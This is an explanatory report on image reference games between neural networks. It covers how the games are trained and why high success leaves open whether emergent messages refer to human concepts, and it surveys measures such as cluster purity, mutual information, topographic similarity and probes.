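# Image reference games: how their design determines whether emergent messages carry human concepts

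## How an image reference game works, and why success leaves meaning open

An image reference game is a cooperative task for two neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. One network, the sender, receives a picture and produces a message about it. The other, the receiver, uses the message to try to pick that picture out of a line-up. The picture to find is the target, and the others are distractors, which together form the target's context for that round. Both networks earn a reward when the receiver picks the target. The symbols in the messages have no meaning assigned in advance. Over many thousands of rounds, the networks develop a protocol, a mapping from pictures to messages, which researchers then try to interpret.

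The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) gives two motives for the work. Simulated players may help explain how human language evolved, and machines that can talk to one another and to people should be more useful. Both motives depend on what the messages refer to. A person could learn symbol 12 if it goes with dogs, but probably not if it goes with pictures whose upper left corner is brighter than average. The two protocols can still earn the same score.

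### From Lewis's signalling game to pictures

The game descends from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Lewis wanted to explain how words could get their meanings by convention when people would already have needed a language to agree on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), he thought of conventions as ways to solve coordination problems that people face again and again. A convention lasts because nobody gains by breaking it while everyone else follows it. It is also arbitrary, since people could have followed a different, incompatible rule and done just as well. Driving on the left, for example, would work in places where people drive on the right.

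*Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) describes a basic model in which a sender observes the state of the world but can only produce a sign. The receiver perceives only the sign but can act, and the payoff to both depends on whether the act suits the state. Lewis's example was Paul Revere's lantern code. The sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern if the British come by land and two if they come by sea, and Revere prepares the matching defence. The reverse code would have worked just as well. *David Lewis in the Lab* (Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues) points out that there are two perfect codes with two states and two signals, and six with three of each. It also describes stable codes that work badly, such as a pooling equilibrium, in which the sender gives the same signal in every state and neither player can improve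 the outcome alone.

Lewis's players were rational and had beliefs about each other. In 1996 another philosopher, Brian Skyrms, showed that natural selection can produce the same signalling without rationality or beliefs, and he later argued that trial-and-error learning can too. Neural networks fit Skyrms's account better because it requires less of the players.

Messages about pictures are harder to interpret than Revere's lanterns. His only states are "land" and "sea", so once you know which lantern count goes with which state, you know what the lanterns mean. A photograph of a dog is also a photograph of something brown on grass, and a grid of pixels with a certain average brightness. The receiver needs only enough information to tell it from the other images shown. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, note that earlier game theory results address when players converge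 on a working code, but leave open which features of a real image the players rely on.

### One round, step by step

Much of the later work starts from the version in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), which used 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car, with 100 photographs of each.

1. The program draws two concepts at random and one photograph of each, and then randomly makes one of the two the target. A vision network, trained beforehand, turns each photograph into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in one version. The players see only these lists.
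2. The sender gets both lists, always with the target first, so the order tells it which one to signal. It computes a score for every symbol in a vocabulary of 10 or 100, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one symbol.
3. The receiver gets that symbol and the same two lists in random order. It converts the symbol and each picture into shorter lists of 50 numbers, then scores each picture by its dot product with the symbol (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up). The higher a picture's score, the likelier the receiver is to point at it.
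4. If it points at the target, both players get 1. Otherwise both get 0.

*Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) changed the game by letting the sender string together up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, and by showing it only the target, which the receiver had to find among 127 distractors. *ReferentialGym* (Denamganaï and Walker, 2020) calls it partial observability when the sender sees only the target, and full observability when it sees the distractors too. This difference determines what kinds of message can succeed, as the arithmetic further down shows. Other variants let the receiver ask questions or have it rebuild the target instead of choosing it. *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) lists the main types.

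### Learning through a discrete message

Networks normally learn by backpropagation. The training program measures the error at the output, works backwards to find whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. This requires the error to change smoothly as the weights change. It does for the receiver's weights but not for the sender's, because the sender outputs a discrete symbol. A small change to a sender weight usually leaves the symbol the same, until at some point it flips from 17 to 18, so there is no slope to show which way to adjust the weight.

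One remedy is a rule from reinforcement learning called REINFORCE. The sender draws a symbol, the round plays out, and the rule makes that symbol more probable for that sort of input if the round went better than usual and less probable if it went worse. Write $\phi$ for the sender's weights, $t$ for the target, $m$ for the message, $R$ for the reward and $b$ for a running average of past rewards. The direction in which to move the weights is then

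$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(m \mid t)\right].$$

No gradient has to pass through the symbol itself. But the learning signal is noisy, because the sender gets only one number per round and no information about what the other symbols would have earned. The problem becomes severe with long messages, because 14 positions and 10,000 symbols allow $10^{56}$ different strings. The receiver also changes during training, so a symbol that failed earlier might work later.

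The second remedy, Gumbel-Softmax, makes the choice of symbol temporarily soft. The sender has a probability $p_k$ for each symbol $k$. Add a random number $g_k$ from a particular distribution (the Gumbel) to each $\log p_k$, and the symbol with the largest total is a fair draw from the sender's probabilities. The trick is to replace "take the largest" with a smooth blend:

$$\tilde{w}_k = \frac{\exp\left((\log p_k + g_k)/\tau\right)}{\sum_i \exp\left((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\right)}.$$

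The message is now about 90% symbol 17, 6% symbol 18 and traces of the rest, and backpropagation can run through it. A low temperature $\tau$ brings the blend close to a single symbol. But a blend of real numbers can carry far more information than a symbol can, and networks trained on blends may do worse when they have to send discrete symbols. Havrylov and Titov saw success drop by up to 20%. Their straight-through version fixes this by sending a discrete symbol forward and using the blend only to compute the slope. This makes the slope slightly wrong, but they found that after 400 updates it almost always pointed within 90 degrees of the true one. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates, although it did better when messages were one symbol long.

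Both methods train the agents only on communication success, which matters more for meaning than the choice between them. Some experiments use a reward of 1 or 0, while others use a graded penalty that shrinks as the receiver's score for the target pulls ahead of its scores for the distractors. None of these formulas refers to dogs or chairs, or to any property the messages ought to track. Human categories can still get in if the vision network that prepares the pictures learned from human labels. Lazaridou and Baroni write that agents develop a code sufficient for the task, and that "hoping that such code will possess further desirable characteristics is wishful thinking".

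### Three things a symbol can stand for

A symbol might track a low-level feature, such as the picture's average brightness or the size of the third number in the list that represents the picture. Such features are properties of the pixels or of that list, and do not depend on what object the picture shows.

A message might instead correspond to a human category, a class that people name and use, such as dog, vehicle or red thing. Most researchers hope to find this kind of message.

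There is also a case in between, where a symbol stands for a concept that people can recognize but English has no single word for. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, looked at random samples of the pictures for which their sender used its most frequent symbols. The sender used one symbol for birds on branches and another for dogs indoors. A third seemed to cover objects that glow in the dark. Each concept is consistent and concerns the content of the scene, and a person who sees a handful of examples can sort new pictures by it. An analyst who only checks symbols against a dictionary of object names would count these symbols as failures, which seems wrong.

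A small example shows why reward cannot distinguish among the three. The game has four pictures, and the sender has two symbols, A and B, and sees only the target. The distractor is always one of the other three pictures.

| Picture | Code 1: animal or vehicle | Code 2: dark or bright | Code 3: behind a fence or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, dark picture, behind a fence | A | A | A |
| Cat, bright picture, in the open | A | B | B |
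| Lorry, dark picture, in the open | B | A | B |
| Bus, bright picture, behind a fence | B | B | A |

Code 1 uses a human category, code 2 uses a low-level feature, and code 3 uses a grouping that anyone can see but nobody has a word for. Under each code, two of the three possible distractors have a different symbol from the target, so the receiver always picks correctly. The third has the same symbol, so the receiver has to guess and is right half the time. The players therefore win an average of 2.5 rounds in 3, or 83%, whichever code they use.

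The two codes are still incompatible. If the sender uses code 1 and the receiver expects code 2, the pair wins in half of the twelve possible combinations of target and distractor, which is no better than guessing. Each code is therefore a convention in Lewis's sense, because other codes would have served equally well. Swapping the letters A and B is harmless, as it was with the lanterns. The choice of which pictures share a letter matters more, but both codes' groupings earn the same reward.

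Adding more symbols does not settle what each one means. With four symbols, one per picture, the sender can win every round. The dog's symbol could then mean "dog" or "dark and behind a fence", and success on these four pictures would be the same either way. A bright picture of a dog in a field would distinguish the two meanings, but the game never includes one.

### The ceiling when the sender sees only the target

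If each message describes only the target, the maximum accuracy depends on two numbers, not on the content of the messages. The calculation is original to this report.

Suppose the sender applies a fixed rule with $m$ symbols, each covering an equal share of the pictures. The receiver sees $K$ candidates, the target and $K-1$ distractors, all drawn independently from the same collection. It has learned the sender's rule perfectly, so it discards every candidate that would have received a different symbol and guesses among the rest.

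Now hold the line-up fixed and let the target be any of the $K$ candidates with equal chance. If three candidates share a symbol, the receiver hears the same message for all three and will be right, on average, for one of them. Each distinct symbol in the line-up thus yields one win among the $K$ possible targets, and the chance of winning is the number of distinct symbols divided by $K$. A given symbol is missing from the line-up with probability $(1-1/m)^K$. There are $m$ symbols, so the expected number present is $m[1-(1-1/m)^K]$, and the accuracy is

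$$A = \frac{m}{K}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^K\right].$$

| Symbols ($m$) | Candidates ($K$) | Blind guessing | Ceiling ($A$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 2 | 50% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 128 | 0.8% | about 94% |
| 2,048 | 128 | 0.8% | about 97% |

The first row's figure is 75% because half of all pairs carry two different symbols, which guarantees a win, and the other half leave a 50% chance. The four-picture game reached 83% because the distractor could never be the target's own picture, an advantage that vanishes in a large collection. Uneven use of the symbols lowers the ceiling. With two symbols in a 90/10 split, the two-candidate ceiling falls to 59%. Distractors that resemble the target would break the independence assumption and lower the score of any code that gives similar pictures the same symbol.

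The two lower rows correspond to a real experiment, in which Dessì and colleagues trained their players on photographs from 1,000 labelled classes, with 2,048 symbols and 128 candidates. A sender that always named the correct class and conveyed nothing else would reach at most about 94% accuracy. A sender that sorted the same photographs into 2,048 equal bins by some meaningless pattern of pixel values could reach 97%. The meaningless code would earn slightly more reward because its bins are finer. When both players saw identical pictures and each had its own vision network, the measured accuracy was 91.2%, which either code could achieve.

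Accuracy also depends on how well training went, which makes it even harder to interpret. Dessì and colleagues varied the vocabulary size in a version of the game where the players saw differently cropped and recoloured copies of each picture. Accuracy rose from 68.8% with 512 symbols to 81.5% with 2,048, then fell to 77.7% with 4,096, although the ceiling rises throughout that range, from about 89% to about 98%. With 4,096 symbols available, the sender used only 2,461 on the test pictures.

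### When the sender sees the whole pair

A sender that also sees the distractor is not limited by this ceiling. Suppose it sends A when the target's list has the larger value on dimension 3, and B when it has the smaller. The receiver compares dimension 3 in both pictures and picks accordingly. With two symbols, or one bit of information, the players can win every round, using a second dimension to settle ties. The same photograph of a dog can get A beside a car and B beside a teapot, so A describes how two numbers compare in a particular pair of images, not the dog. Lazaridou and Baroni give a similar example, in which the players compare average pixel intensity in patches of the two images and may need as few as two symbols.

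Lazaridou and colleagues' simpler sender design used only two symbols and still reached 99% success. The two symbols roughly matched living and non-living things, a distinction that seems to be basic to human semantics too. But a sender that correctly labelled every target as living or non-living, without regard to the distractor, could win only about 75% of rounds. (Their two pictures always came from different concepts, which barely changes this figure.) The rest of the success has to come from comparing the two pictures, and Bouchacourt and Baroni later found direct signs of such comparison in networks of the same family.

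In principle, the trick extends to longer line-ups. With 128 candidates, 128 symbols would be enough to send the target's rank on dimension 3. But when Dessì and colleagues gave 127 distractors to a sender that could see the whole line-up, it scored 31.2%, compared with 91.2% for their sender that saw only the target. The designs differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but networks evidently don't always learn a winning relative code when one exists.

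With two pictures, this is a real possibility at every score. The other sender design that Lazaridou and colleagues tried used 58 different symbols in one configuration and reached 100%, one point more than the design that used two symbols. The two protocols are very unlikely to convey the same information about the pictures, and accuracy alone cannot show what the symbols in either one refer to.

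## Measures of what a message refers to

To find out what the symbols refer to, researchers compare them with things such as category labels, lists of attributes or the numbers inside the two networks. Each comparison has its own score, and the same protocol can score high on one and low on another. A made-up example, small enough to check by hand, shows why.

### A brightness code for eight pictures

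Suppose a sender uses A for dark pictures, B for medium ones and C for bright ones, and ignores everything else. In this collection the animals tend to be in dark woods and the vehicles in daylight.

| Picture | Object | Brightness | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog | Dark | A |
| 2 | Dog | Dark | A |
| 3 | Cat | Dark | A |
| 4 | Cat | Medium | B |
| 5 | Bus | Medium | B |
| 6 | Lorry | Medium | B |
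| 7 | Bus | Bright | C |
| 8 | Lorry | Bright | C |

An analyst who doesn't know the rule wants to use the pictures, the symbols and a list of labels to find out what A, B and C mean.

### Scores based on category labels

Cluster purity is the simplest measure. Put all the pictures that share a symbol into one cluster, find the commonest category in each cluster, and count the pictures that belong to it. If $n_{sc}$ is the number of pictures of category $c$ that received symbol $s$, and $N$ is the total number of pictures,

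$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_s \max_c n_{sc}.$$

This measure is how often you would name the right category if you heard only the symbol and always guessed the most common category for that symbol. With the categories "animal" and "vehicle", you would be right for all three A pictures, two of the three B pictures and both C pictures, which is 7 out of 8, or 88%. The analyst might then conclude that A means "animal".

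She should first shuffle the symbols among the pictures and recompute purity. The average over all possible shuffles is 71%, and 23% of them score at least as high as the real protocol, so a result from eight pictures is very weak evidence. A larger collection would fix that, but not the more serious problem that messages can raise purity by encoding any feature that correlates with category, whether or not the sender has anything like the category. As long as animals tended to be darker than vehicles, the brightness code would still score far above the shuffles.

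In their 2016 experiments, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped their 463 concepts by the symbol the sender used most often for each, and compared the groups with 20 broad categories such as mammal and weapon. Purity was 46% for a sender that used 58 symbols and 21% for one that used two. Shuffling the concepts among the groups would have given about 19% and 6%. Both results are well above chance, but they are hard to compare because using more symbols raises purity by itself. A sender with a separate symbol for every concept would reach 100%, while a sender with two symbols can match at most two of the 20 categories.

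Mutual information deals with part of this problem. It measures how much the symbol $S$ reduces uncertainty about the label $L$:

$$I(S;L)=\sum_{s,l} p(s,l)\log\frac{p(s,l)}{p(s)\,p(l)}, \qquad \text{nMI}=\frac{2\,I(S;L)}{H(S)+H(L)}.$$

$H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity before you learn anything. The second formula is the normalized version that Dessì and colleagues used. It divides by the average of the two entropies and runs from 0 to 1. Needless extra symbols increase $H(S)$ and so tend to lower the score.

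For the invented protocol and the labels dog, cat, bus and lorry, the normalized score is 0.46. That looks like a decent partial match, but shuffled symbols also score 0.46 on average. With only two pictures per label, accidental matches are enough to produce it. Adjusted mutual information subtracts the expected accidental part:

$$\text{AMI}=\frac{I(S;L)-\mathbb{E}[I(S;L)]}{\max(H(S),H(L))-\mathbb{E}[I(S;L)]}.$$

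The adjusted score is 0 for the four object labels, 0.30 for animal versus vehicle and 1 for brightness. Dessì and colleagues instead kept the unadjusted score and used a permutation test, which checks whether the real symbols score higher than shuffled ones. One of their four protocols failed this test, although it succeeded in 92.8% of rounds.

Both scores penalize all confusions equally, so a symbol shared by cats and dogs lowers them as much as one shared by cats and skyscrapers. Dessì and colleagues therefore added a score based on WordNet, a database that links English nouns by "is a kind of" relations. They averaged the closeness of the two labels over every pair of pictures with the same symbol. The usual closeness formula is $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the number of links on the shortest path. In a miniature tree where dog and cat hang from "animal", bus and lorry from "vehicle", and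 animal and vehicle from "thing", two dogs score 1, a dog and a cat 1/3, and a dog and a bus 1/5. In their study, the invented protocol averages 0.39, compared with 0.35 for shuffled symbols.

A high WordNet score shows that pictures with the same symbol tend to have related names. Synonyms, such as two symbols for dogs, don't lower the score. A sender also gets a lower score for sensible groupings of things that are far apart in WordNet's tree, such as things that glow in the dark.

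On real pictures, the two measures can move in opposite directions. Dessì and colleagues tested one protocol on the 1,000 classes used in training and then on 80 new ones. Mutual information fell from 0.58 to 0.53, while WordNet similarity rose from 0.18 to 0.32. Two random pictures are much more likely to share a label when there are only 80 classes, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the symbols worked better on the new ones.

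### Topographic similarity

Messages of several symbols can resemble each other in part, and topographic similarity uses this. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, computed it in three steps. They counted, for every pair of messages, how many symbols one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other (the edit distance). They measured how similar the attribute lists of the two objects were. Then they computed the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values. Written with distances on both sides,

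$$\text{TopSim}=\rho_{\text{Spearman}}\big(\{d_{\text{msg}}(m_i,m_j)\}_{i<j},\ \{d_{\text{obj}}(x_i,x_j)\}_{i<j}\big).$$

A score near 1 shows that objects that are similar according to a list the analyst writes get similar messages. In the invented protocol, two messages differ by 0 or 1, so the score is easy to calculate, and it ranges from 0 to 1 depending on what the analyst lists.

| Score for the invented protocol | Animal or vehicle | Dog, cat, bus or lorry | Dark, medium or bright |
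|---|---|---|---|
| Purity (shuffled) | 88% (71%) | 50% (50%) | 100% (58%) |
| Normalized mutual information (shuffled) | 0.51 (0.21) | 0.46 (0.46) | 1.00 (0.35) |
| Topographic similarity | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

If an analyst lists both the object label and the brightness, topographic similarity is 0.79. An analyst who does not think to list brightness would report a weakly structured code, even though the code follows its rule without exception.

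One of the 2018 games, which used computer-generated scenes and no ready-made attributes, had a similar result. The start and end of the messages consistently gave the object's horizontal and vertical position, but the list also included shape, object colour and floor colour, and the score was only 0.13.

The measure also gives little information about what agents can do with their code. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) calls it the standard way to measure compositionality, the property that a message's meaning comes from the meanings of its parts. The paper found no correlation between its compositionality scores and agents' ability to refer to new combinations of attributes. Untrained networks can also produce messages with some structure, so a positive score doesn't require learning.

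Omoto and Taniguchi (2026), in *EmCom-Diffusion*, object that a code could identify every picture perfectly and still get a topographic similarity near zero if it assigned unrelated messages to similar pictures. That is true, but the low score seems about right for judging whether messages carry human concepts. Such a code would work like a list of serial numbers. The sender and receiver could extend it to new pictures only by knowing the numbering scheme, and a person would have to learn it one picture at a time.

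### Looking inside the networks

Two other methods skip the messages and examine the lists of numbers that the networks compute from each picture. Bouchacourt and Baroni borrowed representational similarity analysis (RSA) from neuroscience. Let $u_i$ be the sender's internal list for picture $i$ and $v_i$ the receiver's. Compute the similarity of every pair of pictures inside each network, and correlate the two sets of results:

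$$\text{RSA}=\rho_{\text{Spearman}}\big(\{\cos(u_i,u_j)\}_{i<j},\ \{\cos(v_i,v_j)\}_{i<j}\big).$$

The cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Because the method compares one set of similarities with another, the two networks can use lists of different lengths, and either network can also be compared with the input.

Suppose both networks in the example reduce each picture to a brightness of 1, 2 or 3, and the analyst measures similarity by how close the numbers are. The sender and receiver then agree perfectly, scoring 1. If the input came from a vision network that arranged pictures as the miniature tree does, the sender's score with the input would be 0.44.

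A high sender–receiver score shows that the two networks organize pictures alike, but not what that organization is based on, which could be brightness rather than categories such as dogs. It doesn't guarantee communication either. When Bouchacourt and Baroni gave the sender and receiver different pictures of the same concepts, the runs that failed to establish communication still averaged 0.74. Comparing the sender with the input is more informative if the input captures object categories. But a low score on that comparison shows only that the sender organizes the pictures differently from the input, so Bouchacourt and Baroni also checked whether pictures of the same concept stayed close together.

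A linear probe is a classifier that an analyst trains after the game. It takes the sender's internal list $u$ and predicts a property such as colour by choosing the class $c$ with the largest $w_c \cdot u + b_c$. It learns only $w_c$ and $b_c$. High accuracy on pictures outside its training set shows that the sender's network encodes the property in a form that a linear classifier can use, but the message may still leave the property out. If the invented sender's list contained a second number, 0 for animals and 1 for vehicles, a probe could classify all eight pictures correctly, while someone who heard only the unchanged messages would still get at most seven right.

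Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues studied a game where the players saw an object in different places, so naming its position was useless. The sender used five messages, one for each of five colours. Yet a probe of its internal representation identified the object's position 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. An analyst with only the probe might have concluded that the messages referred to location.

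Their colour probe shows that a low score can also mislead. It reached only 82%, although the messages sorted the objects perfectly by colour. The sender computes its message from that same list, so the list contained the colour information, but the linear probe couldn't extract all of it.

### Playing with random noise

In the noise test, the trained agents play with inputs that contain no objects. If the receiver picks the target from $K$ candidates significantly more often than $1/K$ of the time, the protocol can work without object content. Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the usual image features with random lists of numbers, and their agents still communicated successfully. Dessì and colleagues used images of random pixels.

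Failure on noise is only weak evidence that messages carry human concepts. The invented brightness code would fail on noise too, and so pass a test meant to catch low-level codes. Dessì and colleagues used noise images of 224 by 224 pixels and drew each pixel independently from the same distribution. The average over 50,176 such pixels varies only 1/224 as much as a single pixel does, so every image has almost the same overall brightness. The sender would give nearly all of them the same symbol, and the receiver would have to guess. If the sender saw both candidates and compared them, however, it could still exploit the tiny difference in brightness. Dessì and colleagues also say that chance performance on noise isn't enough to conclude that symbols have human meanings.

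Agents that succeed on noise may still refer to objects when they see photographs, because networks may treat strange inputs differently. One of Dessì and colleagues' protocols worked well above chance on noise, yet was still significantly associated with object labels on real pictures. Success on noise therefore shows that agents can communicate without relying on objects, not that they always do.

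To test whether a sender compares the two pictures, Bouchacourt and Baroni presented the same noise pair twice, swapping which item was the target. The sender's most likely symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs, which they took as a sign of comparison. However, a sender that described each target on its own would also change its symbol often. With $m$ equally common symbols, its symbol would change for a share $1-1/m$ of random pairs, which is 50% for two symbols but 97% for 38, the number used by one of the original senders of this design. Keeping the target and replacing the distractor would be a cleaner test, because a sender that describes only the target would then never change its symbol.

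### Searching for the meaning

All these scores start from a guess about what matters. Some newer methods produce a dictionary showing which symbol goes with which concept. *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018) took an early step in this direction by introducing context independence. This measure finds the symbol that most strongly predicts each concept, then multiplies the probability that the concept applies given the symbol by the probability that the sender uses the symbol given the concept. The average across concepts is high only if each concept has its own symbol.

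Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, look for the best dictionary overall. They count $q_{wc}$, the number of times word $w$ appeared in a message about concept $c$. A standard algorithm then pairs words with concepts, using each word and each concept at most once, so that the total count is as large as possible. Dividing by the number of words or concepts in each example, whichever is larger, gives

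$$\text{CBM}=\frac{\max_B \sum_{(w,c)\in B} q_{wc}}{\sum_i \max(|m_i|,|l_i|)},$$

where $B$ is a set of one-to-one pairs, $|m_i|$ is the number of words in message $i$ and $|l_i|$ is the number of concepts it should express.

For the invented protocol, one of the best dictionaries translates A as dog, B as cat and C as bus. It fits four of the eight pictures, for a score of 0.50, and has no word for lorry. If the concepts are dark, medium and bright instead, the score is 1. The method searches possible dictionaries, but these can only include concepts already on the analyst's list.

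Carmeli and colleagues tested it on a game in which the sender describes a rule, such as "red triangle", and the receiver judges 40 candidates, of which 20 are targets that fit the rule and 20 are distractors that don't. They used two datasets. Shape has pictures of coloured shapes and 17 concepts. Thing has 100,000 artificial objects described by five attributes with ten values each, which gives 50 concepts. They compared Gumbel-Softmax messages with quantized ones, in which each word is a string of binary digits.

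| Dataset and rule length | Channel | Accuracy | Topographic similarity | AMI | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, 1 concept | Gumbel-Softmax | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Shape, 1 concept | Quantized | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Shape, 4 concepts | Gumbel-Softmax | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Shape, 4 concepts | Quantized | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Thing, 1 concept | Gumbel-Softmax | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
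| Thing, 1 concept | Quantized | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Thing, 4 concepts | Gumbel-Softmax | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Thing, 4 concepts | Quantized | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the Thing games with one-concept rules, the Gumbel-Softmax protocol does much better than the quantized one on topographic similarity but much worse on the dictionary score. It does worse there because its sender used only 18 words for 50 concepts, so most concepts had no word of their own, while the quantized sender used 50 words.

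A separate Shape experiment with much longer binary words had 99.1% accuracy but a dictionary score close to zero. The sender produced 3,899 different words for 17 concepts across 4,000 word positions. Carmeli and colleagues interpret this as extreme synonymy. The result may partly reflect the counting method, which treats two strings that differ in a single digit as unrelated words.

The method needs enough test examples, each correctly labeled. Scores were higher with only 100 samples than with larger sets and stabilized above about 500 samples, so the invented protocol's score of 0.50 is too high. Researchers now often report several scores. *CtD* (2026), for example, uses five, including adjusted mutual information, context independence and concept best matching.

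When a message has several symbols, the meaning might sit in one position or in a combination. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) offers an algorithm that maps pieces of messages to meanings. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, look for rules instead. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Group the messages by the value of one attribute, such as "first shape is a circle".
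2. Find the positions in the message that hold the same symbol throughout the group.
3. Where several positions vary together, treat them as one combined pattern.
4. Discard positions that never change in any group, since they carry no information.

They also include "hyperattributes", which the analyst derives from the basic ones, such as whether both shapes are filled.

Ten senders and ten receivers trained together on each of two image sets. The simpler set has 100 combinations of two shapes and their relative position. With one way of processing the image features, seven of the ten message positions never changed. The remaining three indicated certain shapes, and sometimes only that both shapes were filled, without identifying which was which. No pattern expressed the shapes' relative position. Accuracy was only 23.5%, so the messages evidently left out something important. Examining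 individual message positions is more useful here than the topographic similarity of about 0.13, because it shows what the messages left out.

The second set has photographs of people, animals and round objects, cropped from larger scenes. Accuracy was 94–95% and topographic similarity was practically zero, yet the procedure found between 12 and 25 rules per sender. In one protocol, a whole string of symbols corresponded to the single value "skateboarding". Vanderplaetse and colleagues conclude that this language is holistic, that is, a message has meaning only as a whole. They add that their method may not work well on such languages.

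Rules of this kind also need a chance baseline, which the four steps don't include. In the invented protocol both dogs get A, so the grouping step would find a constant symbol for "dog", even though a cat also gets A and the sender has no concept of a dog. Such coincidences will become more common as the analyst tries more attributes and has fewer pictures for each.

Omoto and Taniguchi measure what messages convey without using lists of concepts. They retrain an image generator to draw pictures from the agents' messages, then measure how closely each picture resembles the original. On 5,000 photographs, the average similarity was 0.247 as measured by DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels or text. Random messages scored 0.022 and human captions 0.438, so the agents' messages carried visual information. But the score doesn't show what that information is, and the generator may add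 plausible details that no message contained. An analyst still has to compare the pictures with the originals and work out what they have in common.

### Whether the receiver uses the message

Every score based on messages and pictures alone has the same gap. It can show that the sender's symbols vary with something in the world while the receiver ignores them. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, call the first of these positive signaling, and use positive listening for the case where a message changes what the other agent does. (*Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, uses the second term more broadly and includes messages that an agent processes and then disregards.)

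Lowe and colleagues demonstrated the gap with a different kind of game, in which two agents exchange messages and then choose actions. A payoff table, redrawn at random every round, determines what each agent earns. They measured signaling by what they call speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$. In games with two actions it was 0.20, compared with 0.001 for random messages, so the agents seemed to be announcing what they would do.

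The experimenters then trained new agents, replacing each message with a random symbol before it reached the other agent. Speaker consistency was still 0.20, even though the messages could not have helped either agent. This happened because each agent computed its action and its message from the same internal layer. That layer had learned to separate situations by the best action, so the messages varied with the action as a side effect. With separate networks for the two outputs, the score fell to 0.03.

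To test listening directly, they changed the message while keeping the situation fixed, and recorded how the other agent's choice probabilities changed. In a situation $o$ where the agent would choose action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid o,m)$ after message $m$, causal influence is

$$\text{CIC}=\mathbb{E}_o\left[\sum_{a,m}p(m\mid o)\,\pi(a\mid o,m)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid o,m)}{\sum_{m'}p(m'\mid o)\,\pi(a\mid o,m')}\right].$$

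The measure is zero if no message makes a difference. Changing the message had practically no effect in 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games.

Image reference games are less prone to this problem. As Lowe and colleagues acknowledge, success is an adequate measure of communication in these games, because the agents can only send and interpret signals. If the $K$ candidates appear in random order and nothing but the message marks the target, a receiver that ignored the message would win only $1/K$ of the time. Success above chance therefore means the receiver uses something in the message.

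The part of a message that the receiver uses may not be the part that interests the analyst. In a two-symbol message, the first symbol could encode brightness and the second object category, and a receiver that had learned to read only the first could still win most rounds. The second symbol would score perfect purity even though the receiver ignored it. To find out which symbols the receiver uses, an experimenter has to change one symbol at a time and see whether the receiver's choice changes.

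The same kind of test would expose the invented brightness code. The receiver would see the same pictures of a dark dog and a bright dog twice, first with message A and then with message C. If it picks the dark dog for A and the bright dog for C, it is interpreting the messages as brightness, however well A and C match "animal" and "vehicle" in the original collection.

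## Evidence that agents signal low-level image features

Researchers noticed early on that agents could win this game without describing objects. Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni (2016), in *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning*, ran a pilot version in which both players saw the same two pictures and the sender described the target with one symbol, which they called an attribute. They tried it on regions cut from photographs, photographs of 100 kinds of object, and drawings of simple shapes. A pretrained vision network first turned each picture into 4,096 numbers.

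Agents with only two attributes still did well, although their success rate never approached 100%. This looked suspicious because no two ordinary words can distinguish every possible pair of objects. The researchers inspected the sender's weights and concluded that the agents were in a sense "cheating". The sender followed rules such as "use attribute 1 if the target has the larger value on dimension 3".

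The receiver's design makes such a code easy to learn. The receiver has a list of weights $w_a$ for each attribute $a$. When it gets attribute $a$, it scores each picture $x$ by the weighted sum $w_a \cdot x$ and tends to pick the picture with the higher score. Suppose training makes the weights for attribute 2 the exact opposite of those for attribute 1, so that $w_2=-w_1$. Attribute 1 then means "the picture with more of what $w_1$ measures", and attribute 2 means "the picture with less". A sender that sees both pictures can always send the right attribute, whatever $w_1$ measures.

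The researchers tested for such codes with a measure called referential inconsistency. If "red" picks out picture X in one round, it shouldn't pick out a different picture over X in another, because X is red too. With two attributes available, both were inconsistent in all three collections, but with 100 available, at most 5% of those used were. The 5% figure may understate the inconsistency, because the test had only 1,000 scenes. With so many attributes, each one comes up in few scenes, so the same picture is unlikely to appear with it both as target and as distractor.

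Lazaridou and colleagues also recognized that a relative code can be meaningful. For example, "the smiling one" refers to the Mona Lisa when the other picture shows a frowning face, but to the other picture when that one shows a broad grin. Evidence that a sender compares the two pictures therefore doesn't show whether people would recognize the property it compares.

### The claim that symbols capture concepts

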